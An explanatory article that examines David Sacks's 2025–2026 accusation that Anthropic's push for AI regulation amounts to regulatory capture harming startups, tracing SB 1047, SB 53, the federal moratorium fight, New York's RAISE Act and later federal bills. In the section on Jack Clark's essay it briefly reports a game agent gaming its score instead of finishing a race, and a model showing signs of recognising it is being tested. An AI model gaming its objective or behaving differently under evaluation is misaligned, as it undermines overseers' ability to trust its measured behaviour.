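# David Sacks's claim that Anthropic's regulatory agenda harms AI startups

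## What did David Sacks accuse Anthropic of?

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency, accused the AI company Anthropic of using fear to win regulation in its own favour. He also blamed it for state laws that, in his view, were damaging startups. He made both accusations in two sentences on the social network X. Anthropic disputed them within days. Sacks kept repeating them through 2026, though by then he objected less to state laws than to the federal laws Anthropic wanted.

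Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021. It develops the Claude AI models. Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and Jack Clark, a co-founder and former technology journalist, was its head of policy at the time of the exchange. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Donald Trump picked him from the firm Craft Ventures for a newly created White House post, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024). He left the post in March 2026, when his time as a special government employee ended, Reuters reported. He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

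### The exchange of October 2025

Sacks was responding to Clark's essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), which Clark first gave as a talk at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, California, and published on 13 October. The essay compares humanity to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But Clark wrote that people who turn the light on today's AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

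Some of Clark's reasons were technical. He argued that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and that larger systems keep showing abilities nobody planned. Anthropic's test report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it had released the month before, recorded a jump in signs that the model at times acts as if it knows it is a tool. Clark also recalled an experiment that he and Amodei had written up at OpenAI in 2016. They had trained a program to get a high score in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle one spot, hitting the same target and setting its boat on fire, without finishing the race. He thought a language model that pursues an imperfect measure of helpfulness has the same problem. AI was also beginning to write parts of the software that goes into its successors. Clark called himself an optimist about the pace of the technology and the prospects of aligning it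 with human wishes, but also "deeply afraid".

Clark wrote little about policy in the essay. He named no bill and asked for no licensing scheme. He wanted AI companies to listen more to labour groups, religious leaders and the general public, and he wanted the public to force those companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and models that misbehave. One passage does fit Sacks's reading. Clark expected some kind of crisis, wrote that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and thought it best to tell far more people what AI companies worry about. Someone who already suspects Anthropic of frightening the public into accepting regulation will find a description there of how that could work. But the duties Clark wanted would fall on companies like his own, and nothing in the essay would give Anthropic an advantage over a smaller rival.

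Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic "is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing". As The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports, he said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and differed slightly in some, and that it had backed California's transparency law, SB 53, only because Congress had not acted. He also replied to Sacks in a thread on X, which Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #138 Part 2* reproduces in full. Clark wrote that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation. He argued that simple rules would help the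 whole industry, especially if a threshold exempted startups, and that Washington was the best place to make them. He likened such rules to the labels on food and medicine. He also argued that modest rules now would make a harsh reaction later less likely, citing the nuclear industry as a warning. This last argument appeals to self-interest, though Anthropic would share that interest with every other AI developer.

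Sacks gave his grounds in more detail when he responded to a Bloomberg column by Lee (2025), *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, which had presented the company as the victim of a campaign. Sacks rejected this, pointing out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He wrote that Anthropic's own strategy was to position itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration", a line quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). He added what Transformer's *A deal not worth making* described as a long list of ways Anthropic had offended the administration. The list included Amodei's comparison of Trump to a "feudal warlord", his criticism of the administration's policy on exporting AI chips, Anthropic's hiring of Biden administration officials, and its opposition to a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws,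 which is the only one of these grievances that concerns state regulation.

In two further posts, Sacks said more about how he thought Anthropic was influencing the states. When Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, defended the company, Sacks took it as proof that the two were working together to impose "the Left's vision of AI regulation". On 20 October he argued with Reid Hoffman, a Democratic donor whose venture firm has invested in Anthropic, and told him the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* took this to refer to the company's opposition to the moratorium and its support for SB 53. Amodei published a formal reply on 21 October.

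### What Sacks had argued before

Lee wrote that the frustration had been building for months before the essay. Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* traced part of it to the hiring of Biden staff earlier in 2025, which had annoyed the Trump officials who worked on AI. Sacks already held that differing rules in many states would stifle American innovation and could lose the country its AI race with China, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that his guiding idea at the federal level had been to unwind existing safety work and let the companies build.

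Mowshowitz, who is openly hostile to Sacks, wrote that Sacks had repeatedly made similar accusations about Anthropic's warnings before October, and that this one was stronger. He also wrote that Sacks had praised SB 53 a week earlier as a good candidate for a national framework. Mowshowitz could remember no other state bill that Anthropic had endorsed outright. If both points are right, Sacks was attacking Anthropic over state regulation in general while approving of the one state law it had clearly backed. He could still hold that California should not set a national rule, but that complaint is about who makes the law and has little to do with its burden on startups.

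### Four claims in two sentences

The post makes four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Anthropic seeks regulatory capture. Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation by a regulated company or industry to its own benefit and against the public interest. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, spelled out how Sacks thinks it works here: Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to pass strict rules, only Anthropic can easily comply with them, and competition from startups and open-source models disappears. To test this one has to look at the rules Anthropic has asked for and at who would bear their cost.

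2. It does so by exaggerating danger. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took this to be the core of the post, namely that talk of AI safety is a commercial tactic. Some observers thought Clark plainly meant what he wrote, among them an OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon and who had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. On the other side, 404 Media noted that many of the industry's harshest critics share Sacks's view that such warnings are self-serving, because they make AI companies look more powerful and valuable. Sincerity does not settle the matter in any case, since people can sincerely exaggerate.

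3. Anthropic is "principally responsible" for state regulation. This is a claim about causes, and "principally" makes it a demanding one. Anthropic would have to matter more than the legislators who wrote the bills, the other groups that lobbied for them and the voters who wanted them. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, made a looser accusation that same week: AI safety groups were using their influence in one state to "sneak in" laws for the whole country. Krishnan's version could be true even if Anthropic played only a small part.

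4. That regulation damages startups. Sacks named no law in the post and no company that had suffered from one. He gave no figures either.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. State laws could be hurting startups even if Anthropic had little to do with them, and Anthropic could be seeking an advantage it has so far failed to get.

### Which models and which startups

Whether an AI law hurts startups depends largely on which models and developers it covers, and AI laws define this with a few technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually go by the amount of computation used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, for example 10^26 FLOP, above which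 a model or its developer falls under the law. A high-end AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP a second, so ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about 116 days to reach 10^26.

A revenue threshold similarly applies a law, or its stricter duties, to developers whose annual revenue passes a set figure, which is $500 million in SB 53. Lawmakers can combine the two tests so that the stricter duties don't apply to a small company that trains a very large model or a rich company that trains only small ones.

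The other term is preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Its supporters point to the "patchwork" of different rules that a company must follow across many states. A patchwork can be a burden even if every law in it is mild, because someone still has to read them all and work out which apply.

"Startup" also covers two kinds of company. Model startups train large models themselves, while application startups build products, such as a tool for drafting contracts, on models trained by others. A law on training frontier models can bind a model startup, if it is large enough, and place no duty on an application startup. Such a law would affect the application startup only indirectly, for example if its supplier raised prices or released a model late. Under a state law on how businesses use AI in hiring, the application startup may be the one that has to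 comply.

Model startups compete with Anthropic, but application startups are often its customers. Clark told Sacks that Anthropic served more than 300,000 businesses, including a new set of startups that run on its models. Rules that drove those companies out of business would cost Anthropic sales, so the motive Sacks alleges is easier to believe for model startups than for application startups. However, Anthropic also competes with some application startups by selling finished products, such as the programming tool Claude Code.

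Sacks has a financial interest in AI too. In July 2025, while he was in office, his firm, Craft Ventures, invested in Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Sacks and the firm say they have sold large parts of their AI holdings.

### From state laws to Washington

By the spring of 2026 Sacks was talking about a different kind of regulation. On 1 March, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration over military uses of Claude, he again brought up the former Biden officials on Anthropic's staff. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, reported that he connected them with a claim by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that under Biden's policy AI startups were "not going to be allowed to exist". This is guilt by association, since Andreessen was describing the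 Biden administration's plans, not Anthropic's.

Sacks made a more substantive argument on the *All-In* podcast of 27 March. He said Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", in which companies would need the government's permission to release a model or to sell AI chips abroad. MRC Free Speech America quotes him as allowing that the company's motive might be ideological. He still called it a form of regulatory capture, on the grounds that such a system favours big companies and puts up barriers that new entrants cannot get over. His original post in October described a deliberate strategy, whereas this argument depends only on the effect on competition, whatever Anthropic intended. That makes it easier to defend, but it stretches the meaning of "regulatory capture", since any rule that large companies find easier to meet than small ones would count.

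Sacks was open to a federal AI law. The day before the podcast, he had said on Bloomberg Television that Congress could pass a bipartisan AI bill within months, and that many Democrats would also like a single national framework. Bloomberg's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026) reported that the White House had published its own framework a week earlier. Anthropic also says it prefers one federal standard to a patchwork, so by this stage the two sides disagreed about what that standard should contain.

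Anthropic published its proposal for binding federal rules in June 2026. At the end of that month, Fortune (2026) noted that Sacks had repeatedly accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and he did so again in August. This time he said that any regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for testing and approval, while China would accept no such constraint. Kahn also reports Amodei's answer that Anthropic tries to design its proposals to slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones.

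Sacks was criticizing state regulation in October 2025 and a federal system by August 2026, and the two criticisms need different evidence. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, which a company can do without delaying a product. A federal agency with the power to approve or refuse a model could hold up a release for months. A light burden under the California law would therefore be weak evidence about the federal system, and a good case against the federal system would not show that Sacks had been right about the states.

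## Which laws and legislative fights were behind the charge?

By the time Sacks wrote his post, Anthropic had taken positions on two California bills and on a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. It had fully supported only one of the bills, SB 53. It had no official position on a third bill, in New York, though Clark had criticised it. Trump's executive order against state AI laws came later, as did the federal bills of 2026.

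### SB 1047, the California bill that failed

Scott Wiener first tried to pass a frontier AI law in 2024, with SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 FLOP. Their developers would have to write a "safety and security protocol", a plan for testing a model and keeping it from causing a catastrophe, and be able to shut the model down. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance on these plans. The state could sue a developer whose plan fell short even if no harm had occurred.

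Anthropic did not support this version of the bill. In a 23 July letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a state agency might well demand the wrong ones. The company had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It wanted the state to make large developers publish a safety protocol and to punish them for lying about it, but to let them decide what it contained. Under this proposal, if a model contributed to a catastrophe, which the bill defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

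Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, drop a rule on uniform pricing for computing power, narrow the protection for whistleblowers, and give developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident. Most of these changes would have made compliance easier for Anthropic. Another would mainly have helped smaller companies, since the bill would have covered a business that adapted another developer's model only if it spent at least $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever was greater. Anthropic also made an early version of Sacks's complaint in the letter, saying it was reasonable to worry that an office with such a vague mandate might harm "the startup ecosystem".

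Wiener revised the bill partly on Anthropic's advice, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*. The revised bill dropped the Frontier Model Division. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what the company had asked for. The bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", Anthropic (2024) wrote, "however, we are not certain of this". Amodei was still uneasy about the mandatory audits and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm happened. He expected the bill to affect large developers and largely exempt smaller ones.

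Others disagreed about the smaller ones. OpenAI, Meta, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. According to Campus Technology, opponents argued that its thresholds and liability rules could unfairly burden small developers. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, pointed out that the bill did not explain how a developer could shut down an open-source model. That would be a problem for any startup building on such models.

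Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, for reasons that had little to do with startups. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a risky setting. He worried about innovation in general but did not mention small companies, and a law that met his first objection would have covered more of them.

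### The ten-year moratorium

The next fight began in 2025, when Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, supported the moratorium, and it was the top priority of large companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The White House argued that fifty sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation.

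Amodei opposed the moratorium in a June *New York Times* article, which The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes. He called the worry about a patchwork of state laws understandable, but the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", because AI might change the world fundamentally within two years. He argued that without a federal plan, a moratorium would stop states from acting with no national policy in place. He asked Congress and the White House for a national transparency standard requiring developers to publish how they test their models and what they do about the risks. Until then, he said, state laws should be just as narrow, and a national standard could later supersede them.

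Amodei accepted preemption in principle but disagreed with Sacks about the order. He wanted a federal rule in place before the state rules ended, while the moratorium would have removed the state rules without replacing them.

The Senate's version of the moratorium tied federal funding to states' AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said it withheld $42 billion in federal broadband funding from states unless they stopped enforcing those laws. Insurance Journal (2025) described a much milder penalty: states that regulated AI would lose access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Republicans were divided over the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who worried about its effect on state child safety and privacy laws, agreed with Ted Cruz of Texas on a five-year version with exemptions, but the deal collapsed during the final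 session of votes, according to Inside Privacy. Blackburn then joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt their amendment to strike the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted to keep it. Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the opponents. Anthropic also opposed the moratorium, but the opposition was so broad that the measure would very probably have failed even without the company's involvement. Sacks later blamed the defeat on Republicans' reluctance to look like supporters of "Big Tech", an explanation that does not involve Anthropic.

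### Anthropic's own proposal, and SB 53

Six days after the vote, Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a proposal meant for use at federal, state or international level. It would require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, certify that they were following it, and release a summary of test results with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would also apply. Models would not need approval before release.

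Anthropic wanted exemptions for smaller developers and asked startups where to set the cutoff. It suggested a threshold of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. California later chose a revenue threshold of $500 million. A startup developing AI models with $200 million in revenue could therefore have been covered by Anthropic's suggested revenue test but exempt from California's stricter duties. But Anthropic offered its figures as examples for discussion, and the spending test would have exempted nearly every startup.

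California was already working on a similar bill. After his veto, Newsom had appointed a group of academics and industry experts to recommend how the state should govern AI, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to fit their advice. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0 before a committee hearing on 16 July, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). In early September, Wiener narrowed the bill to large AI programs.

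Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, four days before the legislature's deadline. It was the first large AI company to do so. KQED thought its support might help pass the bill and persuade Newsom to sign it, since large business and technology groups were still opposed. Newsom signed it later that month. Anthropic's support may have mattered in the final stages, but it came after the Senate's unanimous vote.

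In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) praised the exemptions for startups. It also argued that without a law, developers might be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. Anthropic already published such documents, so the law would add little to its expenses and would stop rivals from saving money by publishing less. This would give Anthropic an advantage over other large developers but would not disadvantage startups exempt from the law.

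The endorsement does give Sacks some support on another point, since a critic could fairly suspect that Anthropic would soon ask for more regulation. Anthropic called SB 53 a foundation to build on. It wanted developers to publish more detail about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules. Amodei also told KQED that the bill could go further. In the same interview, five weeks before Sacks made his accusation, Amodei said that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

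### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on large frontier developers, in June 2025. Anthropic took no official position, but Clark criticised the bill on X. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported his objection that it could put smaller companies at risk. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, replied that this criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill to exclude small companies. Clark also thought a developer might be fined several million dollars for a minor technical breach. He objected to the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, as Anthropic had in California the year before, and said that ideally the whole country would have one rule.

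This episode is evidence against the view that Anthropic is the force behind state regulation. Four months before Sacks's post, its head of policy criticised the most prominent AI bill outside California because it might harm small companies, and the bill's sponsor told him he was wrong.

Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed the bill when Sacks wrote. She proposed replacing its text with California's, and legislators then negotiated the return of some stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would pass the changes in January. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that some safety advocates thought these changes weakened the law considerably. Gounardes's office described the signing as a victory over millions of dollars of lobbying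 by big technology companies, in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the final law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that they liked having similar laws in two large states. Hochul's rewrite thus made state laws more consistent, at least for frontier developers.

### The White House goes after state laws

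In November, after his October post, Sacks tried again to override state AI rules. He and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led an effort to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government (*Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry*, 2025) that the aim was to hold off regulation in New York and California. The effort failed in early December.

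Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He allowed the Commerce Department to review whether places with onerous AI laws should keep their federal broadband money, and he allowed other agencies to withhold future grants. He also told Sacks and other officials to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard". OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had led months of lobbying for federal action, so Anthropic was not the only large AI company trying to shape the rules.

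The order did not itself preempt any state laws. Sacks told a conservative radio host that it was "more of a roadmap to the preemption" and agreed that only Congress could do the rest (The Hugh Hewitt Show, *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*, 2025). He expected the government's best arguments in court to rest on free speech and on the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce. He promised not to challenge state laws on child safety or local decisions about data centres.

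The order named only one state law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Colorado passed the law in 2024 to make developers and users of high-risk AI prevent algorithmic discrimination. Sacks called it "probably the most excessive" of the state laws. He was unsure whether the administration would challenge California or New York, but Axios expected those states' frontier AI laws to be the first targets. Wiener promised to fight the order in court.

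On 20 March 2026 the White House followed the order with a legislative framework proposing a national AI law to Congress. State laws would stay in force until Congress acted, and the White House still lacked support from Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by June she was negotiating with the White House. In return for overriding some state AI laws, she wanted protections for children online and for creators whose voices or likenesses others copy. Her spokesperson said the package would not be a "blanket pre-emption".

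### The federal bills of 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a more detailed draft, the Great American AI Act. They released it for comment in mid-2026 without formally introducing it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher on AI law, writes that some of its transparency rules come almost word for word from SB 53. But the draft goes further than the state laws because it would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for what companies publish. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would get $100 million a year, license independent auditors, and write the rules they work under. In exchange, the draft would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

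Bullock thought this was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that the preemption clause made it worse than nothing as written. Some commentators believed the clause would override only the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law did in practice, in which case the clause could also override part of a Texas law on child abuse images and perhaps many state laws on chatbots for children. It would probably override Colorado's law too, though by then the state had replaced the version Sacks disliked with one that was less demanding for businesses.

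Events had also made it harder to argue for leaving frontier models alone. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with new hacking abilities, and Trump later signed an order for voluntary government tests of frontier models before release. On 12 June, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a related Anthropic model, which in practice made the company withdraw it from the public. Bullock describes this as effectively a licensing regime, with no due process for the company. On 11 June, Amodei had told ABC News that he wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, "in a narrow way" (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*).

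In September the most promising bill was one that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was drafting with Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that people close to the talks saw it as the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would deal with catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Bernie Sanders was preparing a far stricter bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and the California congressman Ro Khanna proposed certifying new models and creating a new federal agency. OpenAI was also urging Congress to act.

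None of these had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January (WilmerHale, a law firm, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026), so the terms of any bargain will probably change. The states have kept legislating. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Newsom signed two more California laws, one on independent assessment of frontier models and one setting up a register of AI auditors.

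### What Sacks wanted instead

Sacks wanted a single national standard, and parts of his proposal are persuasive. Shortly before the December order, he argued on X that AI development is interstate commerce because a company may build a model in one state, train it in a second and run it in a third. MRC Free Speech America (2025) reports that he denied that his proposal amounted to an AI moratorium.

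Sacks's main argument about startups concerned the cost of complying separately in each state. He told The Hugh Hewitt Show that AI companies would have to report to fifty regulators, with fifty sets of definitions and fifty deadlines. He said big companies could always afford this, but startup founders would "get tangled up". The reasoning is sound within limits, because much of the cost of a legal filing does not depend on the size of the company. In a hypothetical case where each state's filing costs $20,000 in legal work, fifty filings would cost $1 million. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year and 50% for a startup that takes in $2 million.

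The objection to fifty different state laws only works if startups have to file under them. SB 53's stricter duties fall only on companies above its revenue threshold, so fifty copies of it would mostly burden companies that can afford lawyers. Colorado's original law is a better example for Sacks, because it also covered businesses that use AI. Sacks also told Hewitt that California's laws would become the rule for the whole country, since nearly all the major AI companies are there. If so, those companies would face one dominant set of rules. It might be a bad set, but the objection about fifty different sets would no longer apply.

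He also leaned against creating a new AI agency, preferring to let existing agencies handle AI in their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would handle its use in developing medicines. In December 2025 he said the White House had not made a final decision.

By September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing a slower pace of development, Sacks was clearer about what should restrain the developers of frontier models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability. Under product liability, a company pays when its defective product harms someone. He argued that this liability and market pressure already disciplined the two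 companies.

Relying on product liability appeals to startups because they can release a product without waiting for permission and pay nothing unless something goes wrong. But a small company cannot pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of being sued deters it less than it should, and money paid afterwards is a poor remedy for mass casualties. Product liability in the United States is also mostly state law, so relying on it would leave a different patchwork of state rules unless Congress wrote a national liability rule. The European Union is doing something similar for its own market. From 9 December 2026, it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove negligence.

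Anthropic had argued for much of this in 2024. In its July letter on SB 1047, it asked California to drop the new agency, stop prescribing precautions and hold developers liable after a catastrophe. It still wanted developers to publish safety plans, partly so that courts could judge developers against them. Two years later, Anthropic was asking for the government to have the power to block models, and Sacks was defending liability as the better approach.

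### What the post can have meant

SB 1047 had failed a year before Sacks's post of 14 October 2025, and the moratorium had failed three and a half months before it. SB 53 had been law for about two weeks, and the RAISE Act was waiting for Hochul's signature. Sacks most likely meant the moratorium and SB 53, both of which Axios linked to the dispute two days after the post.

The best clue to his meaning is an episode of the *All-In* podcast from the same autumn, in which he used the phrase "regulatory frenzy" and talked about California and Colorado. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he said that SB 53 was not bad by itself, but that the trouble would come when startups had to keep up with separate reporting rules in every state. He feared that Colorado's law would force developers to build "woke AI". His complaint in the autumn was about the number of laws that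 might follow SB 53, but by December he was telling Hewitt that the law was "burdensome in and of itself".

On that reading, Anthropic's offence was helping to keep the states free to legislate and then endorsing the first of the new frontier laws. Anthropic did both. But SB 53, the one state AI law it had fully endorsed, did not take effect until January 2026, so no startup was yet subject to it when Sacks wrote in October 2025 that state regulation "is damaging the startup ecosystem". He could point to the cost of preparing for such laws, or to other states' laws such as Colorado's. He could not yet have meant the final RAISE Act, California's 2026 laws or Anthropic's call for a federal power to block models.

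## How did Amodei answer?

Amodei replied directly to Sacks in a statement that Anthropic published on 21 October 2025, a week after Sacks's post. He discussed small companies again in a January 2026 essay. In August 2026 he defended Anthropic's proposals on X after Sacks and an investor criticised him on a podcast. His main argument each time was that Anthropic supports laws that exempt small companies. By August he was also claiming that its proposals help small companies compete.

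### The statement of 21 October 2025

In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies but did not name Sacks. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* reported that Sacks's post had prompted the statement, and 404 Media thought Amodei wanted to calm investors. Amodei devoted much of the statement to grievances unrelated to startups, listing Anthropic's government contracts, the Republicans it had hired, and studies suggesting that its models were not unusually biased.

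On state law, Amodei first addressed the moratorium, writing that Anthropic and many other organisations had disagreed with "a single proposed amendment" to Trump's tax and spending bill and that the Senate had rejected it 99 to 1. This is accurate, and the vote makes it hard to call Anthropic's position extreme. But the moratorium was meant to hold back state AI laws in general, including laws like Colorado's that covered businesses that only used AI. An application startup worried about Colorado's law had good reason to want the moratorium, and an exemption in a California law on frontier models would not protect it from Colorado's.

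Amodei also wrote that he preferred a uniform federal standard to a patchwork of state laws and had proposed one months before. He had made that proposal in a *New York Times* article, which CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* dates to 5 June. He explained that Anthropic backed SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. That is a fair reason for California to act, but a federal standard that doesn't exist yet doesn't help a startup that has to follow several states' rules.

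Amodei has since changed his view of the federal standard. In a post on X, he said he wanted federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum, with states free to be stricter, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported on 7 December in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He was answering a campaigner for AI guardrails who doubted Anthropic's commitment to strong regulation. He conceded that the preemption clauses in a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal law had been too broad. A federal minimum would give companies a common base, but states could still add to it, so the kind of patchwork he called second best in 2025 could survive.

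Amodei's best evidence in October was SB 53. He wrote that the bill exempted any company with annual revenue below $500 million and so applied only to the very largest AI companies. This slightly overstates the exemption, because a smaller developer whose model passes the compute threshold still has some lighter duties, but it is right about nearly every startup. He also argued that the real danger to America's lead over China was selling China advanced chips, not "a single state law that only applies to the largest companies." But Sacks was complaining that autumn about how many states would follow California, and the mildness of one state's law doesn't address that complaint.

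Amodei added that Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect startups and had "proposed an early version of it". This is true but incomplete. Anthropic did suggest a revenue-based exemption in July 2025, about two months before Wiener narrowed SB 53 to large AI programs. But the threshold it suggested, about $100 million a year, was a fifth of the one California adopted, so legislators gave startups that develop models much more room than Anthropic's revenue figure alone would have. 404 Media took Amodei to mean that Anthropic had withheld its support until the bill contained the exemption, but he did not write that.

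The difference between the two figures matters most for companies that grow slowly. Amodei reported in the same statement that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. A startup growing at that rate would go from $100 million to $500 million in about seven and a half months. A company with steady revenue of $200 million could go years without the stricter duties under the higher figure.

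### Startups as customers

Amodei also wrote that damaging the startup ecosystem "makes no sense for us" because startups were "among our most important customers". He said Anthropic worked with tens of thousands of them and partnered with hundreds of accelerators and venture capital firms.

This argument is strong for application startups. A startup that builds a legal research tool on Claude pays Anthropic every time a lawyer uses the tool, so Anthropic earns more as the startup grows. A supplier normally wants its customers' other costs, including legal costs, to be low, because they can spend the savings on more of its product.

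The argument does not cover startups that build AI models, because they compete with Anthropic. If one succeeds, Anthropic may have to cut its prices to keep its customers.

Anthropic could also have startups as customers and still gain from a law that hurts some of them. Suppose startups accounted for $1 billion of its $7 billion in annualised revenue, and a law reduced their spending on Claude by 5 per cent. Anthropic would lose $50 million a year. If the same law kept out a new model developer that would have forced Anthropic to cut all its prices by 1 per cent, Anthropic would save about $70 million. All these numbers except the $7 billion are invented, and no one has shown that SB 53 keeps any developer out of the market. The example shows only that Amodei's "makes no sense" is too strong. Whether a law that hurts startups would benefit Anthropic depends on how much it costs Anthropic's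 customers and how much it costs its competitors.

The customer argument also concerns only Anthropic's motives. A company can sincerely wish its customers well and still back a law that turns out to be expensive for them. By March 2026 Sacks was allowing that Anthropic's motive might be ideological, and the customer argument has little force against that version of the charge.

### What the statement left out

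Amodei answered the charge of "regulatory capture" indirectly, without using the phrase in his statement. He denied that Anthropic had a reason to harm startups and pointed to the exemption in SB 53. In response to the accusation of fear-mongering, he wrote only that Anthropic believed in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits".

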